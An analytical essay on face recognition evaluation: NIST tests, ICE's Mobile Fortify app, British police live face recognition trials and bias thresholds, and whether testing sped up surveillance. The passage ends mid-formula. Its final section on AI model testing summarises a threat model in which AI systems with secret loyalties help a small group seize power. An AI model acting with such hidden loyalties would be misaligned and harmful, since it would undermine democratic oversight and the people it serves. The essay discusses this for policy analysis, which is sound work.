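Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses face recognition on a much larger scale. Its officers can identify someone by pointing a phone at the person's face, using an app called Mobile Fortify. The app was first publicly reported in June 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, which includes a figure of 100,000 uses in a timeline that runs to February 2026. The app draws on about 200 million images from federal and state records, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

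In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, confirmed that NEC supplies the matching technology for Mobile Fortify, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. NEC's algorithms have consistently been among the most accurate in NIST's tests. But NIST's largest test gallery holds 12 million people, and its mugshots show people who stood still for the camera.

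If the false match rate is one in a million and comparisons are independent, a search of 200 million images would return about 200 false matches on average. NEC's search method may do much better, but confirming that would require a test at that scale with photos taken on phones in the street.

There is little public evidence of how often the app is wrong. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony in which a border agency official said the app returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 wrong names in 100,000 searches.

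The department could publish better figures on how well its immigration enforcement tools perform. Its AI inventory gives little detail about this, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. A report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* said the department had not released a policy for the app despite requests from Congress, and that border agents in Chicago had used the app on minors.

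I worry most about how much weight officers may give to a match. Congressman Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told him that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship. Stanley, who quoted Thompson's account, called the practice irresponsible if true. The privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out in a coalition letter that the department's most recent known policy barred officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement.

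ICE and the department do not appear to have publicly cited NIST's results to defend the app. Among the app's critics, EPIC referred to NIST's search report in its letter, and Stanley quoted a NIST study on why photographs taken at border crossings are difficult to match. The trade press drew attention to NEC's high scores. NEC's rank may have helped it become a government supplier, but there is no sign that ICE needed a good score to justify using the app on the street.

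The app is also spreading to local police. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some had access by June 2026. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE's plans could extend it to more than a thousand agencies. Cost was the most common obstacle to face recognition in Virginia's survey, and police who could not afford it may no longer have to buy it. But Virginia's restored rule covers deploying the technology as well as buying it, so local police there may need a new statute before they can use the app, however accurate it is.

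## Tests of live face recognition for British police

London's Metropolitan Police first scanned a crowd with live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. South Wales Police soon followed, at events including the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. No law explicitly authorised either force to use the technology.

### Two ways to count false alerts

The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *"Dangerous and inaccurate" police facial recognition exposed* (2018) that 98% of early alerts in London and 91% in South Wales were wrong. Herald Scotland gave the counts behind those percentages. Fussey and Murray watched the last six of London's ten trials from the control rooms and reported the results in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

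| Trials | Alerts | Alerts confirmed as correct |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2016 and 2017 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| South Wales, to 2018 | 2,685 | 234 (9%) |
| London, June 2018 to February 2019 | 42 | 8 (19%) |

The last row is the source of the 81% error rate that Raji and Fried quoted. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported the same figure and said the Met had attacked the findings. Of the 42 people the system flagged, officers dismissed 16 as not credible matches, lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. The 81% figure is an upper limit because it counts as errors the 20 people whose identity officers never checked. The true share of wrong alerts was between 33% and 81%, and probably near the top of that range, since officers had reasons for dismissing the 16.

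The 14 mistaken stops are also evidence that human review can fail. In each case, an officer had compared the two pictures and found the match credible.

The police divided the false alerts by the number of people scanned, which is much larger. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports an error rate of about 0.1% on that basis for the software of the time. Both kinds of figure can be right, as in the earlier crowd example. Big Brother Watch objected that the police's measure makes the technology look much more accurate than it is. But the police's measure tells passers-by how likely they are to set off a false alert. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the campaigners' measure.

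In a recent pilot at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). False alerts therefore made up 100% of alerts but about 0.0003% of faces scanned. Neither percentage accounts for people on the watchlist whom the system may have missed.

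Fussey and Murray could not tell whether the Met had considered a simulated trial with volunteers on the watchlist, as in Berlin. They found that the force had concentrated on technical performance and had no clear plan for finding out whether the technology was useful to the police. It had also mixed an experiment with real policing, so an officer might be suspicious of someone who, by avoiding the camera, was declining to take part in research. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

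### The Bridges judgment

Edward Bridges sued South Wales Police, with the help of the civil liberties group Liberty, after the force scanned his face twice, once at a protest. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. Schwartfeger (2020) explained in *AFR Technology* that the judges upheld three of his five grounds of appeal. They found that the force had too much discretion over how it used the technology.

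The court also found that South Wales Police had not satisfied itself that its software was free of racial and sex bias. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies may affect different groups. The force had no access to the manufacturer's information and had done no proper testing, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a set of slides by Liberty's solicitor, Goulding (2021). The court did not find that the software was biased. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, explained that the duty concerns how an authority decides, whatever the outcome, so the force could breach it by failing to check for bias.

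Liberty called for a ban after the ruling. South Wales Police said the judgment pointed to a limited number of policy areas that needed attention, Law Gazette reported. The force's view was closer to what happened next, because the court had objected to the lack of a test, which the police could commission.

### The 2022 experiment

In August 2021, a year after the judgment, the Met won Home Office funding for a test. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test for both forces, which used the same NEC software.

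The laboratory recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, most through agencies for acting extras and the rest from the police cadets. In July and August 2022, the participants walked past police cameras during five real operations in central London and Cardiff. The police watchlists did not include them. The laboratory later ran the video against its own watchlist, which held the participants' photographs and about 178,000 police photographs, divided equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. It had a log of each participant's walks past the cameras, about 4,000 in all, so it could count misses as well as false alerts.

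The laboratory used a watchlist far longer than any police watchlist had ever been, so that the test would produce enough errors to study. It then scaled the false alert rate down to a list of 10,000, close to the size the Met had been using.

| Threshold | Listed people found | False alert rate, 178,000 photographs | Estimated rate, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% |
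| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

When the laboratory relaxed the settings for detecting faces, the software found 89% of listed people at the default threshold of 0.60, with an estimated false alert rate of one in 6,000. For a list of 1,000, a size more typical of South Wales, the estimate was one in 60,000. With lists of 2,000 to 4,000, earlier versions of the software had found about 72% of listed people and falsely flagged one in 1,000 of the others.

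The Met has quoted the one-in-6,000 figure, which is based on 12 false matches. If those were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3,400 to one in 11,500. The range should be wider, because the 12 matches came from only seven people. Even so, the improvement over the old software is too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

Test conditions were fairly favorable. All five days were bright and sunny, and the laboratory asked participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, on the busiest day, the software found 91% of people taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter people, probably because others in the crowd blocked the camera's view of them.

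### How the threshold changed the gaps

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 participants. Twenty-two of them were Black, eight were Asian and three were white, although white people accounted for 45% of the walks past the camera and Black people for 29%. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups and judged the system equitable. He recommended that police use at least 0.60 where possible.

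That was good advice, but a test with few errors can easily miss a real difference. At 0.60, with the relaxed detection settings, four of the seven people falsely matched were Asian, three were Black and none was white. If everyone had faced the same risk, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven would be white. This calculation is rough and uses a comparison chosen after seeing the result, so it doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to run a larger test before calling the software fair.

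The software found 83% of the Black women on the list, compared with 90% of everyone else. The gap fell just short of statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the laboratory's cut-off of 0.05.

Either way, false alerts at 0.60 would be rare. At a rate of one in 6,000, a day's crowd of 35,000 on Oxford Street would produce about six.

### From test result to rollout

Computer Weekly reported that both forces reaffirmed their commitment to face recognition after the laboratory published its results. The police's summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, stressed that at some settings, differences between groups were not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch (2023) took the same results as confirmation that the technology had race and sex biases, which the police could reduce through their choice of settings. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and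 Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed the independent test but asked for more oversight.

Use then grew quickly. Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, gave figures from a consultancy that favoured national expansion. Police in England and Wales had used live face recognition 613 times since 2015, and 463 of those deployments took place between January 2024 and late September 2025. The average rose from about 17 deployments a year before 2024 to more than 260 a year.

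The timing suggests that the test helped, but police would have wanted the better software anyway, so the timing can't show how much was due to the test. After Bridges, a force without a test risked losing in court. The laboratory's result removed that obstacle, at least for forces using the same software at the recommended settings.

The Met then put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London, for six months. The cameras scanned more than 470,000 people, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). If the laboratory's one-in-6,000 estimate held there, the cameras would have produced about 78 false alerts. Most alerts would then have been correct, unlike in the early trials. The Met plans to put similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026.

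The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area, but without a comparison area, the cameras' contribution is unknown. It also reported that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The main problem at the 2017 carnival had been stopping or flagging the wrong people, whereas in 2026 police could use correct matches to check on dozens of people whom they then had no reason to arrest.

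### A pause in Essex

Testing led Essex Police to pause its deployments for a while. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes two studies of its software, one by the University of Cambridge and one by the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge researchers, who reported first, found that the software was better at identifying Black men than any other group, so a Black man on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white man wanted for the same crime.

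The laboratory's results arrived three months later and showed a similar pattern, but the laboratory did not consider it statistically significant and found the software equitable at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. The police's chief scientific adviser recommended against going above 55, because the software would miss more offenders at higher thresholds. Essex asked its supplier for improvements, revised its procedures and decided that it could use the system fairly at 55.

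The laboratory reused the video from 2022, and did so again when it tested Corsight's live software (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the video makes products easier to compare, but it also means the police still have no test in conditions such as a wet January evening.

Essex noted that its false alert rate was far below the national limit of one per 1,000 faces scanned. That limit is very loose. The software in the Met's early trials had roughly that error rate. On the busiest day of the 2022 experiment, about 38,000 people passed the cameras, so the limit would have allowed about 38 false alerts.

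### The threshold that police chiefs lowered again

British police also search stored photographs to identify suspects after a crime. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reported about 25,000 searches a month of the Police National Database's roughly 19 million custody photographs. The database used an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm with photographs of 401 of the people from the 2022 experiment and a gallery of about 180,000.

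With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches. The table, from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), shows the results when the laboratory applied a threshold. The last four columns give the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still returned someone.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
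|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the error rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, though that ratio is imprecise because there were so few errors for white people. Black women accounted for most of the gap, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. At 0.70, where errors were common in every group, the rate for Black people was about four times the rate for white people.

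As in any mugshot search, the people at risk of a false match are those in the gallery, and the real database is about 100 times larger than the test gallery.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to show that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

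At 25,000 searches a month, a fall of that size would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. There is no published figure for how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most false positives and reduced correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the forces were mostly losing bad leads, because the laboratory used clear photographs, while police often search with stills from security cameras, where even a correct match may score poorly. The council could have checked the lost leads against solved cases before it lowered the threshold.

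Pete Fussey, who had observed the London trials, asked whether face recognition was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. The Home Office answered that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every possible match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, said this was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT. The data protection regulator complained that it had not known about the bias.

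The equality duty had led the police to look for bias, as the Bridges judges wanted. But the police could still decide that the extra leads were worth the bias, and they did so in private. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the forces were using.

### The rules of 2026

On November 4, 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition. Police could use the technology only when they believed wanted people might be in the area, and independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the plans are part of the Police Reform Bill, and the surveillance camera commissioner supported them but wanted more detail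 on the safeguards.

The same announcement described a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Eleven months earlier, the Home Office had said more carefully that the new algorithm could run "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The difference matters because police chiefs had already rejected a fairer setting once, and a law that required tests but let the police choose the threshold could allow them to do so again. Forces will be able to introduce the new algorithm from 2027, so they may still be using the old one more than two years after their chiefs learned of its bias.

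Immigration officers are also preparing to use live face recognition. Their rules cover watchlist safeguards, cooperation with police and accuracy thresholds (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). The Home Office was considering cameras at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). An accuracy threshold doesn't settle whether officers should scan travellers at all. Parliament could decide that, because the framework proposed in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) would cover public bodies other than the police.

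## Whether the tests sped up surveillance

British police used live face recognition far more often after the National Physical Laboratory tested it, but by then they also had better software, so the test may not explain the increase. Most of the other cases have a similar problem. The governments that pay for tests are usually the ones that want to use the technology, so testing and surveillance can grow together without one causing the other. A test sped up surveillance only if, without the test, police or border agencies would have used face recognition later, less or not at all.

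| Case | Sponsor | Main audience | What it measured | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, 1993–96 | Defense Department | Researchers and security agencies | Searches of up to 1,196 people | Helped: scores encouraged demonstration systems |
| Vendor tests, 2000–06 | Counterdrug office, NIST, FBI and others | Government buyers | Accuracy on stored photographs, some taken outdoors | Mixed: poor outdoor results, but agencies planned to buy on the scores |
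| Logan airport trial, 2002 | The airport | Its managers | Misses and false alarms at checkpoints | Slowed: managers turned to other technologies |
| NIST's continuing test, from 2017 | NIST, with some Homeland Security money | Developers and buyers | Errors on secret photographs | Probably helped, by an unknown amount |
| Video tests and BRIAR, from 2015 | Homeland Security and IARPA | Developers and agencies | Recognition in crowds and at long range | Helped development; effect on use unknown |
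| Study of race, sex and age, 2019 | NIST, at the request of agencies | Agencies, legislators and developers | Error rates by group | Mixed: campaigners and industry both cited it |
| Virginia's 98% rule, 2022 | State legislature | Police buyers | Nothing new; it relied on NIST's scores | Allowed use, but few police took it up |
| National Physical Laboratory test, 2022 | Home Office and police | Police, and courts judging them | Live cameras with volunteers | Probably helped: use rose sharply afterwards |

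The Logan and National Physical Laboratory tests both had volunteers walk past real cameras, but they had opposite effects, because Logan's systems worked badly and the British police's software, tested twenty years later, worked well. An honest test tends to hold back a surveillance tool that works badly and help one that works well.

A test can help deployment in five ways. It can give developers a target, give them feedback, let buyers compare products, lend the technology official credibility, or satisfy a legal condition.

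### Targets and feedback

BRIAR gives the best evidence that targets work. IARPA tied its research contracts to target error rates, and FarSight's developers cut its misses sharply.

NIST's rankings don't come with a contract, but Grother thinks they motivate companies too. In AFCEA's *NIST Program Helps Unmask Facial Recognition Spoofers*, he said that a developer who sees a rival do much better learns that better performance is possible and may "go back to the drawing board".

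The best counterexample is NIST's own search test between 2010 and 2013. Companies knew what NIST measured but made only modest progress compared with the huge gains of the next five years. The target was the same in both periods, but companies had a much better method in the second.

Ngan of NIST wrote in *Facing the Facts to Keep Our Biometrics Secure* that the agency's work "helps companies constantly improve their algorithms". ROC's chief scientist, for example, credited NIST's evaluations with helping the company find racial differences in its software, and the measured gaps then tended to shrink.

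TrueSight Laboratories is evidence on the other side. Singal reported that this little-known company rose sharply in the search table soon after its first verification results. It can't have had years of private feedback under its own name, though it may have learned from NIST's published reports or hired people from older companies. Its success therefore shows only that a company doesn't need a long history in the test to build excellent software.

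NIST contributes little directly to the development of face recognition. In 2019, three full-time employees ran the tests and a fourth maintained the computers, according to NIST's *Questions for Charles H. Romine* (2019). NIST gives companies error rates but no photographs to train on. Even with so few staff, a public ranking can have a large effect, because engineers at dozens of companies may respond to it.

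### Comparison, credibility and law

The clearest case of a test helping a large police system is NIST's 2010 face recognition test, which NIST wrote had supplied "relevant market research critical to the FBI's NGI Program". NGI, or Next Generation Identification, is the FBI's system for storing and searching fingerprints, faces and other biometrics. But this is NIST's assessment of its own test, and an agency doing market research has usually already decided to buy something. The test may have helped the FBI choose a better product without affecting whether the FBI searched faces at all.

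Amazon is the best counterexample, because police departments bought its face recognition although it had never entered NIST's test. The border agency is a mixed case. Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition* reported that the agency was about to upgrade to an NEC algorithm that NIST had rated among the least biased, but NEC was already the supplier. The score may therefore have influenced which version the agency used and reassured people about the choice.

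The credibility of official tests seems to have helped the industry most in arguments over bans. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* describes a trade association that used the 2019 study to argue that the technology's progress was a reason not to restrict face-scanning systems. The strongest supporting case is Virginia, which banned most local police use of face recognition in 2021 and a year later allowed products with a good enough NIST score. Legislators might have lifted the ban anyway, but the official score gave them a standard to replace it with.

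People can extend that credibility to things NIST did not measure. After a NIST official testified that algorithms could be 99 to 99.7% accurate, Representative Thomas Massie asked which kind of error the official meant. NIST replied that 99.7% was the share of people in the gallery whom the software correctly found, and that the figure did not cover false positives. Anyone who had taken it as a general measure of accuracy would not have known the false positive rate, which matters most for scanning a crowd.

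Some agencies have little need for a test score before they deploy face recognition. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, apparently started using Mobile Fortify on the street without publicly citing NIST.

The best evidence that tests could speed up surveillance by helping police meet legal requirements comes from Britain. The National Physical Laboratory's test provided the check for bias that South Wales Police had lacked in the Bridges case, and police use of face recognition then grew quickly.

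In Virginia, by contrast, few departments used face recognition even after the law allowed it. A test that satisfies a legal condition can let agencies act on existing demand, as it probably did in Britain, but it doesn't create much demand by itself.

### Whether the software would have improved anyway

Grother and colleagues wrote in 2018 that NIST's evaluations had "fostered improvements in the state of the art", but in the same report they attributed the huge gains since 2013 to neural networks. Both statements could be true if the tests pushed companies to adopt the networks sooner. But the networks, and most of what developers needed to train them, came from outside the tests.

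In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet greatly improved the recognition of objects in photographs. Two years later Facebook introduced DeepFace, which it had trained on four million pictures of more than 4,000 of its users. Raji and Fried report that DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, cutting the previous best error by 27%. University researchers had released that benchmark, a set of more than 13,000 photographs from the web, in 2007. Facebook had the data, the computing power and a public benchmark without any help from NIST.

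Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, attributed the progress of the past decade mainly to larger and more varied datasets, better network designs, and better loss functions, the formulas that score a network's mistakes during training. Several of the best-known training sets came from the web. They cited a NIST result, a miss rate of 0.13% in a gallery of 12.4 million, as evidence of how far the technology had come, but did not include government tests among the main reasons for the progress.

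The nine years between NIST's video tests offer a rough check on whether testing sped up surveillance. Developers made enormous progress on crowd surveillance in that time without a regular NIST test of it. But NIST was still testing face recognition on photographs, and IARPA was running Janus and BRIAR. Software that improves on photographs will often improve on video too.

The strongest argument for NIST's influence is that the universities' benchmarks measured the wrong thing for surveillance. Labeled Faces in the Wild tests whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person, which Grother and colleagues called an easy task because it tolerates a very high false match rate. DeepFace's score implies that it wrongly matched about 2.65% of pairs of different people, if its errors were evenly split between false matches and missed matches. At that rate, with a watchlist of 500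 people and independent comparisons, each passer-by would wrongly match an average of 13 people on the list.

MegaFace, a later university benchmark, used much larger galleries. But its main score was how often the software ranked the right person first, which doesn't measure how often it falsely matches someone who isn't in the gallery. NIST had been measuring those false matches since 2002. Without NIST, software that gives detectives a list of candidates would probably have improved about as fast, but software for scanning crowds might have improved more slowly.

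Face recognition might have improved almost as quickly without the government tests, because businesses need low false match rates too. A phone that unlocked for one stranger in 40 would be hard to sell, and a phone company can measure that rate without the government's help. In China, police contracts also gave companies money and probably data for developing surveillance software.

The government had more influence in the 1990s, when photographs were scarce. FERET cost $6.5 million and gave researchers a collection that few laboratories could have made themselves. Raji and Fried counted 8,126 citations of it, more than for any other dataset in their survey and over twice as many as for Labeled Faces in the Wild. FERET came out eleven years earlier, and researchers can cite a dataset without depending on it, but FERET very probably sped up research. How much it sped up today's surveillance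 is less clear, because neural networks later replaced or absorbed the methods from this research.

NIST also helped by setting standards for photographs. Romine, in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, told Congress in 2020 that mugshot searches succeeded partly because police had adopted portrait standards that NIST first developed in the late 1990s. Consistent photographs make almost any company's software work better. Those standards may have improved police searches more than several years of rankings did.

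NIST's recent tests probably did more to get good software accepted than to improve it. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe how the past 20 years would have gone without the tests.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

NIST has paid for a study of this kind of question in another field. Since 1992 it has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which gives researchers large collections of documents and compares how well their software searches them. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) compared what happened with a hypothetical world without TREC or its public funding.

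Rowe and colleagues surveyed researchers and got 404 responses, 93 of them from the United States. On average, respondents thought web users could find what they wanted in about half the time it had taken ten years earlier, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar spent on TREC had brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

These estimates are less reliable because they came from people who had benefited from TREC. Of the 93 American respondents, 77 had attended its workshops, and few people can say reliably how much worse a search engine would be without one programme. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, praised TREC but said it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when companies were using much larger collections. Face recognition companies similarly moved ahead of the government once they could train on millions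 of pictures from the web.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of NIST's face recognition tests. A survey would be a start, but three other kinds of evidence would be more convincing:

- **Companies that stayed out.** A tester could buy products from companies that had never entered and run successive versions on NIST's photographs. If these products improved as fast as rivals that started at the same level, feedback from NIST probably mattered little.
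- **Changes in what NIST published.** If publication drives progress, the gaps between demographic groups should shrink faster after NIST starts reporting them. The Federation of American Scientists' comparison of eight companies is a small step in this direction, but it had no companies without access to the figures.
- **Near ties.** The best algorithms sometimes differ by a few errors in 10,000, so it is partly luck which one comes first. If narrow winners then sold much more than narrow losers, the rank itself would be the likely reason.

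The research would be feasible, at least for American buyers, because NIST already has the photographs and the dates of each submission, and many government contracts are public. It would provide less evidence on whether testing increased total surveillance, since a ranking can move sales from one company to another without adding any cameras. To measure that, researchers would need to compare police forces that had access to a test with similar forces that did not, and count the faces each force scanned.

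### The purpose behind the measurements

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019 and argued that government benchmarks had spread police and military aims throughout the field. Their history starts in 1964, when Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, tried to match a photograph to a book of mugshots. They argue that the goal of finding suspects then shaped which tasks researchers worked on, which photographs they collected and how they counted errors. They write that people who improve the technology must acknowledge "its legacy as a military and carceral technology".

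In *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure*, Tucker (2022) similarly traces FERET to the war on drugs and argues that the program's methods and documentation influenced later systems.

FERET's two main tasks support the argument that the tests sped up surveillance, since a laboratory that wanted a good score had to build a mug book or a watchlist system. The argument is weaker for the period after 2007, when researchers also competed on web photographs with no related police task. Even if the tests sped up surveillance, Bledsoe's work suggests that they also resulted from demand for it, because an intelligence agency wanted automated face recognition almost 30 years before FERET.

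NIST says it measures the technology and leaves policy to others. Craig Watson told Scientific American that the agency wanted users and policymakers to see the results "and decide for themselves". This approach gives people who disagree about policy the same numbers to argue about. In 2020, ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* and the ACLU drew opposite conclusions from the same study. They might not have accepted its figures if NIST had also been campaigning for or against a ban.

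But accurate numbers don't make the whole programme neutral. Romine told Congress that NIST's role included research "to advance the use of biometric technologies", and that it was advising the border agency on algorithms, thresholds and galleries. In Biometric Update's *NIST’s Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution*, Grother described two groups that NIST serves, developers and their customers, which leaves out the people in front of the camera. NIST studied race, sex and age in depth after academic work worried its government customers, who asked for answers. Grother also acknowledged that people concerned about mass surveillance need different measurements than a company controlling access to a building does.

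NIST's defence also depends on the public seeing the results. At a Senate hearing in 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Arvind Raman, the nominee to run NIST, to promise full public access to its face recognition results. Raman would not give a yes or no answer, according to Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards, facial recognition oversight*. If NIST kept testing but sent the results only to companies and agencies, it could still help them build and choose surveillance systems, but the public would no longer get NIST's warnings. This has partly happened already with the 2024 video test, since developers received report cards but the public has had no full report.

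Supporters of testing can also argue that companies would have sold untested systems anyway and done more harm. Tampa, Virginia Beach and Rite Aid all used systems that worked badly. Raji and Fried, though critics of the field, give a good example of the problem with companies testing their own products. After researchers reported that Amazon's software performed poorly on some groups, Amazon recalculated its accuracy at a higher threshold, even though its police customers were using a much lower default. An independent tester can test every company's system under the same conditions.

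This argument is strong when police would use face recognition regardless of the test results. It is weaker when failure would have made them stop, as it did in Tampa and eventually in Virginia Beach. Failure is a slow and unreliable safeguard, since Rite Aid kept its system for eight years, but software that works well removes that safeguard altogether.

Suppose two cities each scan a crowd of 50,000 people a day, as in the earlier example. One installs poor software, which gives 50 false alerts a day, and gives up after two years. The other uses a test to choose better software, which gives five false alerts a day, and keeps it for 20 years. Each city gets about 36,500 false alerts in total, but the first correctly picks out listed people about 6,600 times and the second about 66,000 times. Whether the second city is better off depends mostly on whom its police put on the list.

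## Lessons for tests of AI models

Face recognition software does one job, but a general AI model, like the ones behind chatbots, can write code, interpret video, search the web and work through long tasks alone. Someone who wants to watch or control other people could use any of those abilities. AI companies and governments already test models for some dangerous abilities, mainly hacking and help with weapons, but they publish much less about surveillance.

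### What companies and governments test

Several AI companies have safety policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. One example is being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 does not list surveillance among the areas tested under the company's policy, which were chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions.

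Anthropic has a set of "tracking and surveillance" tests, which it said in June 2026 it had updated. These check how a model responds to harmful requests, so a model that refused them all would do very well, however good it was at finding people.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a more informative test, in which it told models to plan and run a multistep influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. Without them, two models completed more than half the tasks, although they would still have needed substantial human direction. Testing surveillance tasks with and without safeguards would show both what a model could do and how much of that its safeguards prevent.

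The US government's tests concentrate on hacking. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On September 15, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that Protect Democracy had obtained 132 pages through a records request and lawsuit, but that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

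NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked with Britain's AI Security Institute. In March 2026 NIST said that a research collaboration on measuring AI systems would inform voluntary standards. A different division of NIST runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the programme that most resembles the face recognition tests. According to NIST (2026), anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model, NIST tests it on secret data, and a public leaderboard shows its name and score.

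### Abilities that could help someone seize power

In April 2025 the research nonprofit Forethought proposed testing for a wider set of abilities. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI could replace these people with systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret.
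3. A few company executives or officials could also have sole access to models that beat top experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.
4. A very small group could therefore stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

Forethought acknowledged that the second and third steps need AI far more capable than the models of early 2025. The second also needs governments or armies to deploy it. But the first step already applies in a small way to face recognition, because a government that uses cameras to pick out protesters no longer needs many willing officers to do that work.

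Forethought wants several independent groups to look for situations in which a model would help with a coup. It also wants auditors to have access to models' inner workings, training data and code so they can check for secret loyalties. NIST's face recognition tests include no equivalent audit, because NIST runs the software without examining how it works.

Testing only the models that companies sell would miss some of the risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company using highly capable models internally could gain great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

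### Public tests of surveillance ability

No public test seems to measure how well a general model can carry out surveillance from start to finish, for example by identifying the people at a protest, finding their accounts and following their movements. Public tests do exist for some of these steps.

The nearest thing to a government test is Public Safety Visual Event Recognition, one of AITE's first three tasks. The specification from NIST (2026) describes 3,000 sets of three frames from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. For each set, the model answers whether there is evidence of a public safety event. The specification does not define "public safety event", so it is unclear whether a protest would count.

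NIST treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that 1% of sets show an event. There are then 99 uneventful sets for each eventful one, and 20 × 99 = 1,980, which gives the formula:

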